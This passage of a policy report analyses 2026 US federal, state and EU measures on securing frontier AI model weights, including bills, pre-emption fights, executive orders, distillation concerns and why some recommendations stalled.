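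MeriTalk's account of the bill mentions no duty to secure weights. The NSA might use its recommendations to ask for better security, particularly for a model that turned out to be very good at hacking, but a thief could have copied the model by the time the NSA asked.

The AI Cyber Defense Act, which Representatives Pat Harrigan and George Whitesides introduced on 22 October, would direct NIST to define distillation attacks together with industry, and to develop voluntary standards for detecting and preventing them. NIST would have to start talking to companies within 180 days and publish the standards within a year of establishing them, but MeriTalk notes that the bill sets no deadline for developing them. Whitesides said the aim was to keep China and others "from stealing our progress".

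Both bills count as "proposed", but neither would add a duty to protect weights if it passed.

### Whether federal law has displaced the state laws

Congress can override state laws by passing a federal law that conflicts with them or expressly replaces them, which is called pre-emption. It has not done so for AI. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. By March 2026, supporters of pre-emption had failed twice to attach it to unrelated bills, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*.

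The administration has tried other methods of curbing state AI laws. Executive Order 14365, of 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for certain federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides some state AI laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Alan Butler, head of the privacy group EPIC, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state AI laws. He is right that an executive order can't repeal a state law. The task force can ask a court to strike one down, but at the end of November it was unclear whether its work would lead to a ruling before Congress acted.

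Federal pressure has probably had more effect on pending state bills than on enacted laws. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill that would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans. The bill had cleared a state House committee without dissent but then died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

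SB 53 therefore remains in force, and nothing has displaced RAISE or SB 315. The state rating is "binding" for a disclosure duty, based on California alone, and "none" for a protection duty, because no state specifies how secure a lab's weights must be. The federal rating is "withdrawn" for disclosure and "proposed" for protection, since the FRONTIER Act could set a minimum level of protection for labs in general. The federal protection rating is "ordered" only for labs that work for the Pentagon, because of Section 1513.

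A federal law could still change the states' grades. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) said that the June draft, with its three-year limit on state AI laws, could override all three frontier laws. The FRONTIER Act as introduced is narrower but targets the same three laws. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in outside auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that Trahan's rewrite would let states keep any law that is more protective than the federal one. SB 53's 15-day deadline would probably not qualify as more protective.

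Even the original clause might allow states to require labs to protect their weights from sophisticated attackers, as SB 1047 would have, because such a requirement does not concern transparency, audits or incident reports. Developers would argue that the federal framework already covers weight security and rules out a second standard, and a court would have to decide.

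## Why some recommendations were adopted and others stalled

What labs asked for is a poor guide to what governments did. By December 2026 the European Commission could fine a lab for protecting its model weights badly, a power that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had asked any government to create. Both companies had requested threat briefings, but there was no public sign that these were taking place in the United States.

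Five other possible explanations each fit part of the American record. A measure might be adopted because companies are free to decline it, an existing agency can act without a new law, it costs little public money, a visible event forces governments to act, or it can survive a change of government. The EU's duty to protect model weights contradicts three of these, since it is compulsory, required a new law and followed no publicly known theft by a foreign state.

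### What set older security rules going

In the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (2025), Mitch, Malone and colleagues examined how the United States came to impose security rules in other industries. The study lists eight sets of rules but gives the total as seven. They also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity between January and March 2025. Some officials were reluctant to talk during the change of president, and few interviewees worked at a lab.

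| Rules for | What set them going | Who runs them |
|---|---|---|
| The electricity grid | Repeated blackouts | An industry body, with a federal regulator |
| Payment cards | Widespread fraud | An industry council |
| Health records | Theft of patient data as records went digital | The health department |
| Chemical plants | Fear of theft or sabotage | CISA, until the law expired in 2023 |
| Nuclear plants | Fear of a radioactive release | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
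| Contractors' classified work | The need to share secrets with companies | The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency |
| Contractors' other sensitive defence data | The need to share it with companies | The Pentagon |
| Cloud services for federal agencies | The need to store government data | The General Services Administration |

For AI, the study sets out four approaches:

- **A law.** A Commerce Department agency would set compulsory standards, roughly at SL3 for basic controls and between SL3 and SL4 for the most powerful models. Government hackers would test those labs, and the agency could suspend a lab's operations.
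- **A condition of federal sales.** Only developers that met security standards could supply federal agencies.
- **An industry scheme.** Labs would certify one another's security through a shared body and could expel members.
- **Voluntary cooperation.** The government would help with standards, intelligence, test attacks and vetting.

Mitch and colleagues don't choose between the policy options. They think the choice should depend mainly on how dangerous the models are expected to become, in policymakers' view, and whether the market gives labs enough reason to protect their models. Section 4(c) of NSPM-11 closely resembles voluntary cooperation, which they rate lowest for the security it would achieve and among the easiest for industry to accept.

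### Letting companies decline

Almost every federal measure now operating for labs is voluntary, and the history of Executive Order 14409, on early government access to powerful models, suggests that compulsory ones would be hard to adopt. President Trump was due to sign the order in front of AI executives on 21 May 2026 but called off the signing hours beforehand. The draft, printed in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, let developers choose whether to give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before releasing it to other partners. It already contained the clause ruling out compulsory licensing.

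Accounts differ on who stopped Trump's AI executive order. According to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), three people spoke to Trump in the final hours: Elon Musk of xAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI czar who still advised him. Semafor reports that the order's opponents found allies at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. Musk and Meta both denied stopping the order, and according to The Standard's *Who killed Trumps AI order*, they said the conversations took place after Trump's decision.

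Sacks reportedly argued that labs already cooperated, that reviews could slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary process might become compulsory. But Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they favoured the draft, according to Fortune (2026), and Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives urged Trump to sign it.

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. BGR, a lobbying firm, identifies two notable changes. The access period fell from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14, and the agencies must also consult the Commerce Secretary. Citing one unnamed source, Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits Sacks with shortening the period and keeping the framework voluntary when others wanted it compulsory. It also reports that he and Ryan Baasch, the economic council's deputy director, pushed for the clause against licensing.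 If so, they had probably succeeded by May. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought Sacks had secured the delay but lost the larger argument, because Trump then signed practically the same document.

Trump objected to the May draft on the grounds that the United States was ahead of China and the order "could have been a blocker" (The Washington Times, 2026). Tech Policy Press disputed that description because the draft would not have required any company to submit a model. After Trump signed the order, Senator Bernie Sanders said it did almost nothing to protect Americans. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made the opposite objection, that the order was voluntary in name only, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026).

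Competition with China is a reason both for and against strict rules on securing model weights. Mitch and colleagues accept that such rules could slow American labs, favour the largest of them and help Chinese rivals that face no such rules. But a rival that steals the weights gets the result without doing the work, so weak security can also erode the United States' lead. A 90-day wait before release gives the lab that waits no comparable benefit.

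Making a measure voluntary did not ensure that it would start. Participation in both the AI information-sharing centre and the section 4(c) partnerships would be voluntary, but neither had publicly opened by 4 December. California and the EU, meanwhile, made their rules compulsory. The explanation that governments prefer voluntary measures fits Washington best, where it explains the form of measures better than whether agencies carry them out.

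Older voluntary schemes also give some reason to doubt the results. The power grid's industry body started with voluntary standards after a 1965 blackout that affected more than 30 million people. Some companies did not fully follow them, but Congress did not give the body power to penalise companies until 2005, after the largest blackout in the grid's history. The Pentagon let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity until a 2019 audit found that some lacked multifactor authentication, a measure RAND lists at SL2 or below for labs.

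### Acting through an existing agency

An agency can act quickly when it already has the legal power. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Secretary sent the company a letter ordering it to cut off every foreign national's access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Congress moves more slowly. Eleven bills from the Great American AI Act package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, as Saxena reported.

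However, most of the stalled measures also belong to existing agencies. The NSA could brief labs without a new law, and so could Britain's NCSC and NPSA, but the two British agencies have no public programme for doing so. An agency can do little with its legal powers if it lacks staff or a clear instruction to use them. The health department's team for investigating breaches, which at one point had 60 investigators, shrank by 30 per cent between 2010 and 2023 while the number of incidents rose substantially. CISA has lost about a third of its staff, which could similarly hold back help for labs.

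Some existing arrangements also depend on Congress more than they appear to. CAISI still lacks formal authorisation, which the draft Great American AI Act would have provided along with $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Companies that share information about attacks rely on a 2015 law to protect them from lawsuits and antitrust claims, and the same draft would have renewed that law, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026).

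The EU moved more slowly. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not penalise a lab for weak security until August 2026. In return, the AI Office can demand information and examine models under published law. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts this with the American order, under which officials use a classified threshold to decide which models to examine. Existing powers therefore help explain why some governments acted faster, but not why agencies with those powers left so much undone.

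### Costing little public money

One possible explanation is that governments adopted the measures that cost them little. Nevo's secure data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars, and no government has agreed to build them for labs. The measures governments issued, such as the NSA's guidance, the distillation advisory and the British code of practice, cost very little to write. The legal duties in SB 53 and EU law also cost governments little, because the labs pay to comply.

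But several cheap measures also failed. President Biden's order on federal sites would have made tenants pay for everything, including security, but his successor revoked it. The British government has not added security to its published criteria for AI Growth Zones, though doing so would take only some officials' time. Nevo's proposed channel for employees who receive threats would need little more than a telephone number and trained staff to answer it.

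Governments have also offered money for AI data centres without tying it to lab security, through the EU's gigafactory fund and the Trump order on data centres. For a site that would get public money anyway, the extra cost of security is only part of the total cost. Cost explains the lack of SL5 sites well, but it does little to explain why other recommendations stalled.

### Waiting for a visible event

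Three of the sets of rules in the RAND study followed repeated and publicly visible blackouts, card fraud and thefts of health records. AI labs have had no comparable theft. The case for protecting weights therefore rests mostly on what a foreign state might do, and legislators who vote for it cannot cite any victims.

Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview in April was probably the most influential event for AI policy in 2026. The model was so good at finding software flaws that Anthropic limited access to it and, through Project Glasswing, let selected defenders use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Axios describes the June order as an attempt to strengthen American defences after models like Mythos revealed alarming weaknesses. The order therefore dealt with hacking ability, software flaws and early access, but not with how labs guard their weights.

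The Commerce Department's directive of 12 June had the same focus. Officials and Anthropic disagreed about a possible jailbreak. The directive covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the government did briefly control which insiders could use a frontier model, but it chose them by nationality without checking whether any posed a risk. Anthropic suspended access for all customers to avoid breaching the directive. The government lifted the controls after the company added safeguards, according to *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (Zimmermann, 2026).

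Mythos may also have strengthened the case for lab security, since a model that can break into banks is a more attractive target for theft. The June order lists protecting American intellectual property from theft among its purposes, and NSPM-11, which offered labs help, followed three days later. But the AI Action Plan had already stressed lab security in July 2025, nine months before Mythos, so that concern did not depend on Mythos. The model seems to have added urgency mainly to questions about what models can do and who may use them.

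Distillation is the form of copying for which officials can cite a specific case. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that rivalled the leading American ones and whose weights anyone can download. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said the government had evidence that Moonshot had improperly used American models to build it. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that the Treasury Secretary raised the possibility of sanctions the same week. Less than two months later, the agencies published their advisory naming six Chinese companies.

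Congress concentrated on the same problem. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese AI models, which found that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. Its recommendations include sharing threat information and strengthening defences, which could also help against theft, but none of its five headline findings concerns stolen weights. In the foreword, the chairmen recall that a House committee warned about Huawei and ZTE equipment in 2012. Despite the warning, phone companies kept buying the equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to pay to deal with it.

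A spying scandal does not necessarily lead to better security for labs either. Lau and colleagues describe how one scandal gave momentum to proposals for tighter controls on chip exports, because it involved a company that sells chips and another already under suspicion over sales to China. They mention no proposal for vetting staff at AI companies.

#### Khanna's letters

On 30 September 2026, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI). He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to their model weights, and for details of their defences. He warned that a theft by China could immediately wipe out the American lead in AI.

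Alper reports in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that few cases of stolen weights are publicly known. The companies did not immediately comment, and no public reply had appeared by 4 December. They may have answered privately, with good reason, since thieves could learn from a detailed public reply which methods had come closest to working.

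The lack of a known theft probably weakens the case for strict rules, but weak rules also make thefts less likely to become known. Under SB 53, a lab that discovers a theft has no duty to tell the state unless someone dies or is injured. Health companies, by contrast, have to report breaches, and the health department publishes every one that affects more than 500 people. If California published a similar list for model weights, it might be empty, but legislators could then treat the lack of reports as evidence that thefts weren't happening.

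The EU adopted a security duty for AI developers without waiting for a theft. Negotiators added rules for general-purpose models to the AI Act after ChatGPT's release, when the debate was about how such models might harm the public. As late as November 2023, France, Germany and Italy wanted codes of conduct for these models instead of binding rules. The security duty was one line in a much larger law on product safety, so it didn't need a separate vote. It probably also helped that most of the companies it would affect were American.

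American governments have also acted on risk alone. Congress regulated security at nuclear and chemical plants to prevent disasters, and Biden's 2023 order required labs to report how they protected weights, although no state was known to have stolen any. California's legislature passed SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it. A visible theft would make strict rules easier to pass, but events seem to influence which dangers officials work on more than whether they work on any.

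### Surviving a change of government

Most of the measures graded "withdrawn" ended after Trump replaced Biden. Trump revoked the reporting duty on his first day and the siting rules six months later, and his officials stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule before its main requirements took effect. These measures were all based on presidential orders or agency rules, whereas SB 53 and the EU's AI Act are legislation and remain in force.

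The legal form matters less than this suggests. The scheme that protects classified information at contractors still operates, though it dates from Executive Order 12829, which President George H. W. Bush signed on 6 January 1993, 14 days before handing over to a Democrat. Biden's order on federal sites lasted only six months after he signed it, six days before a Republican succeeded him. Contractors need the 1993 scheme to win classified work and the government needs it to share secrets with them, so both would lose if it ended. But no lab had signed a lease under the Biden order when Trump revoked it. The rules for chemical plants rested on a statute, but CISA lost the power to enforce them when the statute expired in 2023.

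A new government can also strengthen a measure. NSM-25 directed agencies to look for threats to AI companies, and its replacement, NSPM-11, added a list of ways to help the companies directly. CAISI began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute and continued under a new name, with more emphasis on national security. In Britain, however, Labour has not yet introduced the binding rules it promised before winning power in 2024.

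This explanation accounts well for which measures remain, but it explains little about why a government adopts a measure, because nobody knows at that point whether the next government will keep it.

### What the November elections could change

The Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Hashim thinks strong AI legislation is now much more likely (*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, 2026). But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. A binding duty to protect weights would therefore need some Republican votes in the Senate even if Trump signed it, and more in both chambers if he vetoed it.

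National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* points to a way round part of this problem by attaching AI provisions to a bill that has to pass, such as the annual defence bill. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Commerce Committee, wants enforceable safety standards written by NIST, independent audits before release and compulsory incident reports. NIST could include the protection of weights in such standards. Congress could also give CAISI a permanent legal basis and a budget, which would make it harder for a later president to close CAISI.

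States can pass laws without the president's agreement. The Democrats won full control of six more states, any of which could copy SB 53 or revive SB 1047's requirement for reasonable protection against sophisticated attackers. A Democratic Congress is less likely to override such laws.

The quickest change could come through investigations. Franzen (2026) notes in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that the new majorities gain the power to investigate, bargain over spending and block nominees. House Democrats have already asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours, but, like Khanna's letters, this is only a request. From January, a committee with subpoena power could require the same companies to say, behind closed doors if necessary, whether anyone has tried to steal their weights. The committee would not need a new law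 or Trump's signature to do this.
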